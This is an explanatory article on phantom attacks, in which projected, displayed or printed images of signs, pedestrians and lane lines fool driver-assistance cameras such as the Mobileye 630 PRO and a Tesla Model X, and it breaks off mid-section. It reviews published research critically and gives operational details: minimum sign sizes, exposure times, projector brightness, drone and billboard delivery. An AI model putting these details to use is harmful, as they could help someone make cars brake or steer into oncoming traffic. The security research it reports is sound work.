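# Phantom images projected or flashed at driver-assistance cameras

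## How driver-assistance cameras read the road and what a phantom image is

In a phantom attack, an attacker projects, displays or prints an image of a road sign, a lane line or a person, and the software that processes a car's camera images classifies it as real. Driver-assistance systems warn the driver or control braking, speed or steering, while a human remains responsible for driving. A false detection can therefore cause anything from a wrong speed limit on a display to an unexpected stop.

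A group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, including Ben Nassi, Yisroel Mirsky and Yuval Elovici, ran the experiments that established the subject and began publishing on it in 2019. The group first tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera with a small display that owners add to an existing car, and then a Tesla Model X. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, covered both and concentrated on images that appear only briefly. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.

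### From a camera frame to the brakes

Several pieces of software connect the camera to the brakes, each working on the output of the one before it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a complete chain of this kind for a simulator and describe it, including its settings for stop signs, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving software.

The software processes 20 frames a second. An object detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled images, draws a box around every object it finds in each frame. It assigns each box a class, such as stop sign or pedestrian, and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a set threshold. In systems that read signs, traffic sign recognition then interprets the contents of the box and passes the result to the driver or the car's controls.

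A detection in a single frame has no effect on its own. Detectors make mistakes in individual frames, so a tracker smooths these out by linking boxes from frame to frame. In the simulator, the tracker opens a record for a stop sign once the detector has found it in four frames, which takes a fifth of a second. It deletes the record only after 40 consecutive frames, or two seconds, without the sign.

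The software also needs to know how far away the sign is, and a single camera does not measure distance directly. One version of the simulator takes the distance from a map. Another uses the pinhole camera model. If a sign of real height H fills h pixels, and the lens has a focal length of f pixels, the distance Z is

Z = f × H / h

where H comes from the standard size of the sign. Take f = 1,000 and H = 0.75 metres: a sign 30 pixels high comes out at 25 metres. A picture of a stop sign half that height, standing 12.5 metres away, also fills 30 pixels and produces the same answer. Nothing in the formula separates a full-sized metal sign from a smaller image of one closer to the car.

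Sensor fusion may then combine the camera's objects with data from radar, ultrasonic sensors, a map or LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The planner takes the resulting list of objects and computes the car's stopping distance, v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is a safe deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. At 25 mph that is about 18 metres. When a tracked stop sign comes within that distance, the planner slows the car. A controller running 100 times a second converts the plan into throttle and brake commands. If the sign's record disappears, the planner speeds the car up again.

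With these settings, even a brief false sign can affect the car. The tracker starts a record after four frames and keeps it for two seconds after the image disappears. A car already within braking distance would spend those two seconds slowing from 25 to about 10 mph for a sign that is no longer there. This is a calculation from one research simulator's settings, and a car on sale may use quite different numbers. But the delay is meant to keep the tracker from losing a real sign when a lorry hides it for a second, so other trackers built for the same purpose are likely to have some delay too.

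### Systems that warn and systems that act

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The driver remains in charge through Level 2. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the driver watches the road. Shen and colleagues place Tesla's Autopilot at Level 2. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on a single trip.

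For phantoms, the distinction between systems that warn and systems that act is more useful than the SAE levels, which do not quite follow it. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) puts the Mobileye 630 PRO at Level 0 because it only alerts the driver. Automatic emergency braking does act, but SAE International excludes it from the taxonomy because it intervenes only momentarily, and Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* lists it under Level 0 beside blind-spot warnings. A phantom pedestrian could therefore cause hard braking in a car with no automation above Level 0.

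A phantom that fools a warning system can cause harm only if the driver reacts to the warning, but a system that controls the car acts first and the driver then has to correct it. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), a study of systems that hold a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, emphasises how much drivers and basic safety mechanisms contribute to preventing attacks. However, emergency braking does little against an attack that makes the car brake.

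### Phantoms, split-second phantoms and altered signs

The Ben-Gurion group's summary of *Phantom of the ADAS*, reprinted by Paganini (2020), defines a phantom as a "depthless object" intended to make a driver-assistance system perceive it as real. The object can be an obstacle, a lane or a road sign. The group first considered images from projectors and digital screens, and some of its members added printed images in 2022. Under this broader definition, a phantom is any flat projected, displayed or printed image that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object.

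A split-second phantom attack shows an image long enough for a driver-assistance camera to detect it, but briefly enough that the driver can easily miss it. According to Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, the attack relies on two weaknesses together, that the system perceives displayed imagery as a real object and that the imagery has to appear for only "a few milliseconds". The durations in the experiments were longer. The Mobileye unit needed about 100 milliseconds, and the advertisement in the 2021 demonstration showed its stop sign for 500. If a stop sign appears on the car's display, the system has detected the image. Mirsky says in Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* (2020) that the driver "won't even notice at all", but only an experiment with drivers can confirm this.

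A stop sign projected on a wall is the simplest example of a phantom. It is a creation attack because the camera system reports a sign where there is none. It is an ordinary phantom attack if the projection stays on all evening, and a split-second phantom attack if it lasts only a fraction of a second.

A pedestrian in an advertisement on the side of a bus is also a phantom if the system reports a pedestrian. Such phantoms can be unintentional, since a well-known research detector puts boxes around the people in ordinary advertisements. *bAdvertisement* (2022) exploited the same weakness deliberately by embedding a road sign in a printed advertisement, which a Mobileye 630 PRO interpreted as a legitimate sign. This is not a split-second attack, because print cannot flash. The term "depthless" also does not fully fit the pedestrian on the bus, because the picture is flat but the bus behind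 it is solid and would return a radar echo. A cross-check for any solid object would therefore accept this pedestrian but reject one projected onto open road.

A real stop sign with a pattern of light projected onto it is not a phantom, because the sign exists and the attack interferes with its recognition. In *SLAP* (2021, first released in 2020), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues projected a computed pattern onto a stop sign and, in dim conditions, made detectors miss it in up to 99% of frames. Such a pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a change computed to make a model misread its input. Projecting it is an alteration attack, in the broad sense that includes hiding an object as well as changing its reported type. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes much the same distinction, describing computed perturbations as exploiting a model's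 vulnerabilities and phantoms as "plausible false features" that exploit its intended function. A person would also call a projected stop sign a stop sign, so the detector's error is to treat it as one that the car should obey.

### Why a detector accepts a picture

Nassi and his co-authors trace the problem to training. Engineers train a detector on labelled images of real objects until its error rate is low enough. They say the detector learns to match geometry, edges, outline and colour, and a good picture of a pedestrian has all of these. The training images included no projections labelled as fake, so training didn't penalise the detector for accepting one. In their summary in Paganini, they therefore describe phantoms as a fundamental flaw of models that never learned to distinguish real objects from fake ones, rather than bugs that a programmer can patch.

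This hypothesis can be partly tested. If a detector works by matching features, removing a feature should make it reject an image only if the match uses that feature. In the 2019 tests by Nassi and colleagues, the Mobileye unit accepted speed-limit signs in the wrong colours, even in black and white, but rejected them in all seven wrong shapes. That is evidence that this device matches signs by shape and not by colour.

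Images that rely on general features should also work on detectors other than the one the attacker started with. *PHANTOM* (2025) studies anamorphic pictures, which are distorted so that they look right from one viewpoint. It reports strong transfer between detectors and attributes this to the edges, textures and spatial arrangements that such networks all respond to. The paper measured the transfer, but its explanation is an interpretation, since training on similar images could also make detectors fail together.

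Testing the claim about missing labels requires a different experiment, which is to train a network on labelled phantoms and see whether it can tell them from real signs. The Ben-Gurion group did this with a detector that checks context, surface, light and depth, and it separated the two well on the group's own data. So a camera image can contain enough information to reveal a projection. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary detectors fail only because they lack such examples, since the group trained an additional network and left the original detectors unchanged.

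Training data cannot fully explain why a car with other sensors reacts to a phantom. A Tesla Model X slowed for a projected pedestrian although its radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the car treated the phantom as real despite the conflict between its sensors. They guess that it follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, though they could not inspect its design. The guess is reasonable, because a system that required its sensors to agree would reject the phantom but also a real pedestrian whom the radar missed. In the report reproduced by Americans for Ben-Gurion University, Nassi himself said that a system that ignored whatever its other sensors failed to confirm would probably have some accidents.

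### What the attacker needs

Phantoms require less knowledge of the target than most earlier attacks on car cameras. In Shen and colleagues' survey of work from 2017 onwards, a white-box attacker knows the system completely, a grey-box attacker lacks some of that knowledge, typically the model's internal weights, and a black-box attacker has no access to the internals. Two thirds of the attacks they surveyed assume a white-box attacker. A phantom attacker can be black-box, because an ordinary picture of a stop sign requires no computation against the model. The attacker still has to know that the target responds to stop signs and, for a split-second attack, roughly how long its camera needs to see one, which implies some prior testing on a similar system.

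An attacker using stickers or graffiti has to visit the sign. The Ben-Gurion group first proposed two ways to avoid this, projecting a phantom from a drone or inserting one into the video on a hacked billboard. *bAdvertisement* later added a third, in which the tampering happens at the printing house. The researchers tested a drone against the Mobileye unit, but used a television in place of a hacked billboard. Nassi and colleagues consider one attacker who wants to harm a particular driver and another who wants to cause disorder across a neighbourhood or a highway.

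Projected light leaves no trace once it is switched off, and the group claims in its summary that phantom attacks leave no evidence at the scene. That claim covers only the scene, and other evidence may exist. A hacked billboard may hold records of the intrusion, a dashcam may have recorded the image, and a printed advertisement stays in place.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system reports what the attacker intended. If an attacker shows a phantom stop sign five times and the camera system reports a stop sign four times, the rate is 80%.

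A phantom detector added to this example gives each reported sign a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The four phantoms score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and five real signs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the detector rejects everything above 0.35, it catches all four phantoms, a true-positive rate of 100%, but also rejects one of the five real signs, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers the false-positive rate to zero but lets through the phantom that scored 0.4. The true-positive rate is then 75%, and the attack success rate is 20% because one of the five attempts still succeeds.

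AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen phantom scores higher than a randomly chosen real sign. The phantom scores higher in 19 of the example's 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a phantom and a real sign, so the AUC is 0.95. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

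A detector with a high AUC can still be impractical, because cars pass far more real signs than phantoms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a car that passed 300 signs a day would ignore about three real ones daily, even if no one ever attacked it. The true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of zero or near zero is usually more informative than the AUC.

Attack success rates need similar care, since fooling the detector does not always change what the car does. Shen and colleagues simulated a printed stop sign designed to escape detection. At 15 to 30 mph, the detector missed it in more than 99% of close-range frames, but the simulated car still stopped in every run, probably because the tracker still had a record of the sign from farther away when the car reached its braking distance. At 10 mph, without a map to fall back on, the car did not stop. Only 7.4% of the surveyed work on camera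 object detection, including the Ben-Gurion group's drives in a real Tesla, had measured effects on the whole vehicle.

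## Speed-limit signs projected by a drone against the Mobileye 630 PRO

The Mobileye 630 PRO, the first device the Ben-Gurion group tested, cannot brake or steer, so a projected speed-limit sign can at most make it display a wrong number. The unit was easy to study because the researchers only had to drive past a sign and check the display. In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues first used this method to find out which projected signs the unit accepts, and then tried projecting one from a drone.

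### The windscreen unit

An authorised installer mounts the camera under the rear-view mirror and the display in front of the driver. According to Mobileye's user manual, the unit beeps up to 2.7 seconds before a possible collision with the vehicle ahead, and up to 2 seconds before one with a pedestrian crossing the car's path. Above 55 km/h it warns a driver who drifts out of a lane. Above 30 km/h it shows the gap, in seconds, to the car in front. One optional function acts on the car by switching the high beams on and off on dark roads. Nassi and colleagues tested none of these functions and concentrated on road signs.

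When the unit detects a speed-limit sign, it shows a large icon for one second and then a smaller one at the side of the display as a reminder. The driver can turn on an alert, off by default, that makes the icon flash when the car exceeds the limit by a chosen margin. The unit takes the limit from the most recent sign it detected, so a false sign stays in place of the true limit long after the projection ends, until the unit detects another sign or drops the reminder.

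Aftermarket driver-assistance systems like the 630 PRO, which are fitted to existing cars, are in decline. Mobileye (2024) announced in *Mobileye to Wind Down Aftermarket Solutions Unit* that it was closing its business in these systems because manufacturers increasingly build driver assistance into new cars. It also said it would support existing customers "over the medium-term", so some units are likely to stay on the road for years.

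### Tests against a white screen

For most of the tests, the researchers projected the sign onto a white screen from a portable projector on a tripod about 2.5 metres away. While the sign was showing, they drove a Renault Captur fitted with the Mobileye 630 PRO in a straight line at about 25 km/h. This let them vary the sign's size, colour, shape and number separately.

The researchers varied the size of the projected sign over five runs and recorded the distance at which the unit detected it. The unit never detected signs less than 16 cm across. It detected larger signs at distances from about 5 to 16 metres. The real stop sign Lovisotto and colleagues bought for their experiments was 60 cm across, so the Mobileye unit detected signs far smaller than real ones. This fits the pinhole formula, by which a 16 cm sign at 5 metres fills as many pixels as a 60 cm sign at almost 19 metres.

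These distances leave little time. At 25 km/h, a car covers 16 metres in 2.3 seconds and 5 metres in 0.7 seconds. At 90 km/h, it would cover them in 0.6 and 0.2 seconds, but the study includes no tests at such speeds.

The unit accepted every wrong colour but rejected seven shapes, including a rectangle, a hexagon and a star. Nassi and colleagues conclude that it considers only the shape of a sign when classifying the content. That goes too far, because the unit also has to read the number, and it ignored many round signs with unfamiliar numbers. The rejection of rectangles may not hold everywhere. According to the manual, the unit recognises signs that are valid under the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road signs. But speed-limit signs in the United States are rectangular, so a system built to read them would have to accept that shape.

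A detector that doesn't rely on colour is easier to fool with a projector. A projector can only add light, so the black digits of a projected sign are patches of unlit wall, and daylight washes out the red ring around them. Lovisotto and colleagues found that they could produce a smaller range of colours on a surface as the surrounding light increased. This is a serious problem for a computed pattern that depends on exact colours, but a phantom speed limit only needs a visible ring and legible digits.

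### How daylight weakens a projection

The group made 20 drives for every hour of the day to test the effect of daylight. The unit accepted some projected signs at all hours, but the attack worked best in the evening and at night. In *Signs from above* (2019), the technology site Ars Technica says the graph of success rates runs roughly from twilight to noon on a cloudy day, and that attacks were "reasonably likely to succeed even in fairly bright conditions".

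Each hour had 20 drives, so a single drive changes the hourly success rate by five percentage points. Ten successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. The general decline from night to midday is therefore more reliable than any difference between neighbouring hours.

The optics predict such a decline. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and one lux is one lumen per square metre. If daylight supplies A lux and the projector adds P lux to the bright parts of the image, the contrast between bright and dark parts is

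C = (A + P) / A = 1 + P / A

One of the group's projectors was rated at only 100 lumens, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a later Ars Technica report. Spread over one square metre, 100 lumens gives 100 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues give the light at sunset as roughly 40 lux under cloud and 400 lux under a clear sky. The bright parts of the sign would then be 3.5 times as bright as the dark parts under cloud, and 1.25 times as bright under a clear sky. At 5,000 lux, a plausible level for a cloudy midday, they would be only 2% brighter.

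Halving the projected picture's width and height makes it brighter, because the same light falls on a quarter of the area, raising 100 lux to 400. In ambient light of 5,000 lux, this increases the contrast from 1.02 to 1.08, which is still low. This may partly explain why the attack sometimes worked by day, since the unit accepted such small signs. However, the camera has to be closer to a smaller sign to capture it with the same number of pixels.

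The white screen also favoured the attacker, because bricks, windows and stains on a wall add edges and patches of colour that can interfere with the digits. A plain grey wall would dim the picture but leave its contrast the same, since it reflects less of both the daylight and the projector's light. The hourly results therefore describe one projector on a good surface. Nassi and colleagues point out that a better projector might raise the success rate.

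### Speed limits that do not exist

The group also projected 21 speed limits, chosen to include values that real roads do not use, and recorded what the unit displayed.

| Projected limit (km/h) | Displayed limit (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 | 110 |
| 190 | 110 |
| 0–4, 6–9, 27, 43, 150, 160, 170, 200 | No reading |

Nassi and colleagues conclude that incorrect speed limits are effective at misleading the unit. They say it classifies such signs as similar ones instead of ignoring them. Their results support a weaker claim. Of the 21 values tested, the unit gave no reading for 15, displayed the value 5 correctly, and turned only five into a different limit that it recognizes. Even without the single-digit values, which it almost always ignored, it responded to only 5 of the remaining 11.

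The five conversions give some idea of how the unit reads numbers. A classifier with a fixed list of signs has no entry for 69, so it can only report the closest match or, if nothing matches well enough, no sign. With 69, 71 and 88, the unit kept the first digit and replaced the second with a zero, whereas rounding to the nearest ten would have turned 69 into 70 and 88 into 90. But keeping the first digit would also have turned 43 into 40, and the unit did not read 43. The three-digit results are no easier to explain. The unit read 180 and 190 as 110 but did not read 150, 160 or 170, although all five differ from 110 only in the middle digit. The paper gives one result for each value and doesn't report the number of attempts, so some of this may be chance.

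In all five conversions, the displayed limit was lower than the projected one. None of this restricts an attacker much, since an ordinary speed limit in the wrong place is enough. In its drone test, for instance, the group used a limit far too high for the street.

### The drone test

For the last experiment, the researchers mounted a portable projector on a drone and drove the same Renault through an urban area. Ars Technica describes the location as a narrow university street. The drone's operator projected a speed-limit sign onto a building near the passing car. The street's limit was 30 km/h, but the unit's display changed to 90 km/h. Company executives told Ars Technica that this was not a vulnerability, because the system had detected an image of a road sign and accepted it.

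The test shows that the attack can work outside the prepared setting, with a flying projector, a real wall and a moving car, but not how often it works. The paper describes one success and doesn't give the number of attempts, so the drone might have succeeded on the first try or after many failures. The 20 drives per hour don't establish the drone's success rate, because they used a projector on a tripod facing a white screen.

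Wind is one reason to expect a lower success rate. If a drone tilts by one degree while projecting from 10 metres away, the picture moves by about 17 cm, roughly the width of the smallest sign that the unit detected. A sign has to be visible for only about 100 milliseconds, so the picture does not have to stay still for long. But the operator still has to aim at a suitable wall in the second or two when the car is close enough. The study did not measure wind, the drone's movement or how accurately it was aimed.

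Nassi, Nassi and colleagues presented the work again at a workshop in February 2021, as *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*. The table of speed limits and the single drone demonstration are the same, but the claim is more cautious. The group had written in 2019 that an attacker with a projector was "effectively remote controlling a targeted car", but now wrote that the projected signs cause the unit to issue false warnings. This wording fits the evidence better, because the driver controlled the car throughout.

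### What a driver might do with a false limit

Neither version of the study measured how drivers respond to a false limit. The unit's settings suggest that the effect depends on whether the false limit is too high or too low. If a driver has turned on the speed alert with a margin of 5 km/h and is doing 50 in a 30 zone, the icon should be flashing. If a phantom then raises the displayed limit to 90, the flashing stops until the car exceeds 95, and a driver who knows the street may notice nothing unusual. A phantom that lowers the limit would make the icon flash at someone driving legally, who might then slow down unexpectedly. With the alert off, as it is by default, either phantom changes only the number on the display.

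Some evidence suggests that drivers follow speed limits shown inside the car. In *Driving Behaviour and Usability*, a simulator study by Payre and Diels, 20 drivers complied with motorway limits shown on a phone fixed to the centre console. But signs above the road showed the same limits, so the study provides little evidence of how drivers respond when a display contradicts the road. Drivers have good reason to distrust a display that shows 90 on a narrow street.

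Drivers may also have learned to discount these displays. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, road-tested the speed-limit systems in newer cars, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. With no attacker involved, the best car showed a wrong limit in roughly 1 in 10 events and the worst in about 1 in 4. Frequent errors make drivers less likely to obey a false limit, but they also make people less likely to suspect an attack.

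### Why the pedestrian warning is harder to trigger

A false pedestrian warning could have a more immediate effect than a wrong speed limit, because a series of loud beeps might make a driver brake hard. But the 630 PRO's pedestrian warning works only in daylight and between 7 and 50 km/h. A projected figure would be clearest at night, when the warning is off, and would have very little contrast in sunlight. An attacker with a projector would need a place or time dark enough for the figure to show but bright enough for the warning to work, such as a heavily overcast evening. The manual does not give the light level at which the unit switches between day and night.

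Whether the alarm sounds also depends on the picture's position. The unit sounds the alarm when someone is crossing in front of the car and a collision is imminent. If it detects a pedestrian in the danger zone but a collision is not imminent, it displays a green figure and stays silent. A pedestrian projected onto a building beside the road, where the drone projected the speed limit, would probably not set off the alarm.

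This protection applies only to projected pedestrians. The manual does not limit sign recognition or the warning for vehicles ahead to daylight, so a projected picture of the back of a car might work at night, though Nassi and colleagues did not try one. Daylight is also much less of an obstacle to other phantom pedestrians. A digital billboard can be bright enough to read at noon, and a printed figure is easiest to see in daylight, when the unit's pedestrian detection is active.

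## Projected pedestrians and lane lines that make a car brake or steer

The Mobileye 630 PRO can only warn its driver, so the Ben-Gurion group used a Tesla Model X to test whether a phantom can make a car brake or steer. The car had hardware 2.5, then the latest version of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla's press kit, quoted in *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, lists eight external cameras, a radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. The group projected a pedestrian in front of the car and, in a separate test, lane lines.

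### The projected pedestrian

With permission from the local authorities, the group closed a road and projected a human figure onto its surface. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* opens by describing projections from drones, but also quotes Nassi saying that the group projected the man from the side of the road. According to the Ars Technica report, an assistant held the projector because of local drone laws. Nassi told Threatpost that the group reshaped the figure to look straight to the car's camera and brightened it because a road reflects light poorly.

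The driver set the cruise control to 18 mph and approached the figure. A pedestrian appeared on the car's dashboard display, and the car slowed to 14 mph. The group's summary in Paganini gives these two speeds but not the number of trials, so the result could come from a single run or the best of several.

The group also does not report a control run, a drive along the same road with the projector switched off. Cars of this kind sometimes slow down for no visible reason. In 2022 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into unexpected deceleration under cruise control in newer Tesla models, with no attacker involved. Such a coincidence is unlikely here because the dashboard showed a pedestrian. That is weaker evidence against another explanation, that the cameras might have detected the assistant, a real person near the road. A control run with the assistant in place would have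 shown whether the car reacted without the projection.

The pedestrian on the dashboard display shows that the software detected a person, and the drop in speed on the speedometer shows that the detection probably reached the controls. The group also projected a picture of a car, which the Tesla displayed as a real one, but the summary reports no change in speed, so that test is evidence only of detection.

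### How far the car was from an emergency stop

Press reports overstated the car's response. A WIRED article, reprinted by Ben-Gurion University as *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, says the team made a Tesla stop for a pedestrian who appeared for a fraction of a second. According to the group's own figures, the car was still moving at 14 mph, and the group presents the test as an ordinary phantom attack, not a split-second one. Neatorama's *Tricking Tesla's Autopilot With A Projector* (2020) notes that the car still ran over the projection.

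The car slowed from 18 to 14 mph (8.0 to 6.3 metres per second). Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the car kept (14/18)², or about 60%, of its energy. A real pedestrian in its path would still have been in danger unless the car braked further.

The drop from 18 to 14 mph could have been gentle slowing or a brief jab at the brakes, which would feel very different to a passenger. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the deceleration in Shen and colleagues' simulator, the drop takes half a second and just under 4 metres, while a full stop from 18 mph takes 2.4 seconds and 9.5 metres. At 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the same drop takes about a fifth of a second.

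A driver following at a normal distance can manage a drop of this size. Even if the Tesla lost the 4 mph instantly, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would come only 2.7 metres closer. The group reports no test at motorway speed, where longer or harder braking could be much more dangerous.

Several things could have ended the slowdown early. A flat picture looks upright from only one viewpoint, so the figure would have become distorted as the car approached. The car's headlights also light the same patch of road, which reduces the picture's contrast. Either effect could have made the detector lose the figure, leaving the planner with no pedestrian to brake for. Alternatively, the software may have braked gently from the start because the other sensors did not confirm the pedestrian.

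Perspective could also have affected the estimated distance. A picture lying flat on a level road always appears below the horizon in the camera's image, whereas an adult whose head is higher than the camera extends above the horizon. A projected figure can therefore look like a short person nearby or a tall person farther away. If its feet are 10 metres from the camera and it fills as many pixels as a person 1 metre tall would at that distance, software that assumes a height of 1.7 metres will place it at 17 metres. The position of the feet would still indicate 10 metres. It is not known which estimate the Tesla used.

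A pedestrian dummy in the same place would have been a useful comparison. If the car had also slowed only to 14 mph for the dummy, its mild response to the phantom would reflect how it treats pedestrians in general at that speed. If it had stopped fully for the dummy, that would suggest the phantom was less convincing, either because the camera stopped detecting it or because other sensors affected the response.

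### Lane lines toward the oncoming lane

The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, January 2020) reports that phantoms also made the Tesla steer into the lane of oncoming traffic. According to Threatpost, the projected lines veered toward the other side of the road. With Autopilot steering, the car followed them and crossed a yellow line. The group's summary does not give the car's speed, the length of the projected pattern, the distance the car travelled past the line or the number of attempts.

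A typical lane-centring system repeatedly finds the lane lines in the camera image, fits a curve to each, calculates a path midway between the curves and steers the car toward it. If the software mistakes projected lines for the edges of the lane, it calculates the wrong path, and the controller follows that path as designed.

This can happen quickly, so a driver may have little time to intervene. A car 2 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.75 metres on each side. At 18 mph, a path five degrees off the lane's direction moves the car sideways 0.7 metres per second, so its wheels reach the line after about one second. These figures are examples, not measurements from the test.

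In the Tesla test, the car's owner braked and took control after Autopilot went in an unsafe direction, according to the Ars Technica report. The test shows that the car began to leave its lane, but not where it would have gone if the driver had not intervened.

Ars Technica argues that even this response "doesn't seem so bad", because Autopilot is meant for a fully attentive driver and the driver took over as intended. Tesla made the same point about attentive drivers in an email to the researchers, quoted by WIRED. Mirsky replied that people do not keep their full attention on the road while using Autopilot. Ars Technica also cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel. The owner in the test presumably knew something unusual was about to happen, so this takeover is weak evidence of how quickly an unsuspecting driver would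 react.

Tesla also declined to comment on the behaviour of a car whose internal configuration someone had manually changed. The group had used a stop-sign function in the car's software, but left that demonstration out of the January paper because the function was experimental and Tesla had not yet deployed it. The group told Threatpost that it had not influenced the behaviour that made the car brake or steer. That is plausible, since neither test depended on reading a stop sign, but a repeat in an unmodified car would be stronger evidence.

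Both tests are limited to darkness. WIRED says that the projections fooled the Tesla at night, when they were visible. MotorTrend, quoted in the forum thread *Tesla's autopilot driver assist system tricked by ghostly projections on roadways*, said it was unclear whether they would have any effect by day. The Mobileye results suggest that they would be much weaker in daylight. A road surface is also probably a worse target than a white screen, because light striking it at a shallow angle spreads over a larger area.

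### Why radar and ultrasonic sensors did not veto the phantom

Neither radar nor ultrasound can confirm real lane markings, which are paint with almost no height, so these sensors could not expose the projected lines. A check for depth would reject the real lines along with the projected ones. Checking the camera against other evidence, such as a map or the movement of surrounding traffic, could still expose a false lane.

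A real pedestrian, unlike a lane line, has a solid body that can return an echo. The group's "better safe than sorry" explanation is that the car acts on what its camera detects even without support from the other sensors. This assumes that the camera software detected a person, that the other sensors detected nothing there, and that the car's software compared these results before it slowed the car. The dashboard supports the claim about the camera. It is reasonable to infer that the other sensors detected nothing, since a patch of light returns no echo, but the group does not report their output. Nothing in the published results shows that the software compared them.

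The group's wording became firmer over time. In its January 2020 summary, it wrote that such a policy is "probably" the reason, and Ben-Gurion University (2020) also presented this as the researchers' belief. By 2021, Nassi and colleagues wrote that the Model X "resolves the disagreement" between its camera and depth sensors by treating the phantom as real. They made this claim alongside a test in which the car stopped for a stop sign in a television advertisement. Radar can detect a television because it is a solid object, so the pedestrian on the open road is better evidence that the sensors disagreed.

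The ultrasonic sensors may have played no part. ArenaEV describes them as short-range sensors for parking and detecting close objects. At 18 mph, a sensor with a range of 5 metres would detect a pedestrian about 0.6 seconds before impact. Even braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 4 metres to stop, so a system that relied on this sensor alone would have only about a tenth of a second to react and apply the brakes.

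Radar reaches much farther, but stationary objects are difficult for it to interpret. It measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of the returning wave, known as the Doppler shift:

f_d = 2 × v × f₀ / c

Here v is the closing speed, f₀ is the radar's frequency and c is the speed of light. For a 77 GHz radar on a car travelling at 8 metres per second, the shift is about 4,100 hertz. A person standing in the road produces this shift, but so does a signpost or a metal cover directly ahead, so the radar can use it to identify a stationary object but not to tell whether the object is dangerous.

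Software that braked for every stationary radar echo would brake constantly. Fortune (2016) reported Tesla's plan to build a list of harmless objects, such as road signs and bridges, that could appear as threats on radar. Tesla said the system would not act on radar-based decisions until its data showed that "false braking events would be rare". Similarly, barjohn, a member of an owners' forum, writes that radar detects stationary objects but the software apparently filters them out. The forum explanation is informed speculation and does not establish what the test car's software did in 2020.

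If the software ignores most radar echoes from stationary objects, a missing echo is weak evidence that an object is a phantom. The radar might then report no usable object for either a phantom or a real person standing still, and the car would rely on its camera in both cases. The sensors would not be in conflict, but to an outside observer the result would look exactly the same as if the software favored the camera whenever they disagreed.

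Crashes into stationary vehicles also make it hard to accept that the cars follow a general "better safe than sorry" policy of braking whenever any sensor indicates an obstacle. Tesla's manual, quoted in an article on dotat.at about collisions with stopped fire engines, warns that the cruise control "may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", especially above 50 mph. According to US accident investigators cited by Carrier Management (2019), a Tesla in a fatal 2016 crash was not designed to stop for such an object. A general braking policy should have helped in these cases. The evidence better fits a narrower policy of slowing down when the camera detects a pedestrian.

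The software could also combine the sensors by probability, without any special rule for disagreements. Suppose the odds of a pedestrian being ahead are 1 to 50 before the camera detects anything. A camera detection is 100 times as likely with a pedestrian ahead as on an empty road, so it raises the odds to 2 to 1. The radar detects nothing for 40% of real pedestrians and on 95% of empty roads. If it detects nothing this time, the odds are multiplied by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, which leaves a 46% chance that the pedestrian is real.

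Whether the car should brake then depends on the costs. If hitting a person is R times as bad as braking unnecessarily, braking is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies

p > 1 / (1 + R)

With R at 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, far below 46%. Even if a radar that misses only 1% of pedestrians detected nothing, the probability of a real pedestrian would be about 2%, and the car should still brake. But hard braking in dense traffic can itself cause a crash. If that reduces R to 20, the threshold rises to almost 5%, and with the better radar the car would not brake. Gentle braking risks less harm than a full stop, so a system that weighs these harms might slow a little for a doubtful pedestrian. A drop from 18 to 14 mph would be consistent with this, but also with the other explanations.

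The numbers in this example are invented, but the example illustrates why requiring radar confirmation is not an obvious improvement. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Attacking Driverless Cars with Projected Images* (2020) proposed requiring it and alerting the driver if the radar found nothing. Another replied that some phantoms, such as the road signs the group projected onto trees, appear on objects that radar can detect.

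Access to the car's software or internal logs could separate these explanations. The logs would need to record the radar's output, whether the software discarded it, the combined system's confidence and the braking requested by the planner. Without that access, the experiment shows only that the other sensors did not prevent a slowdown, not whether their readings conflicted with the camera's and were overruled or played no part in the decision. The question does not arise in the same form for later Teslas, because the company began switching to cameras alone in 2021, according to WhichCar's *Tesla*.

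### Projected lane lines on model vehicles

The Tesla tests lack repeated trials and controls. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, published in March 2026, has both, but its vehicles are small research robots. The experiments used a JetRacer, which steers like an ordinary car, and a Yahboom X3, whose wheels let it move in any direction. All the measurements in the paper's main results come from the Yahboom.

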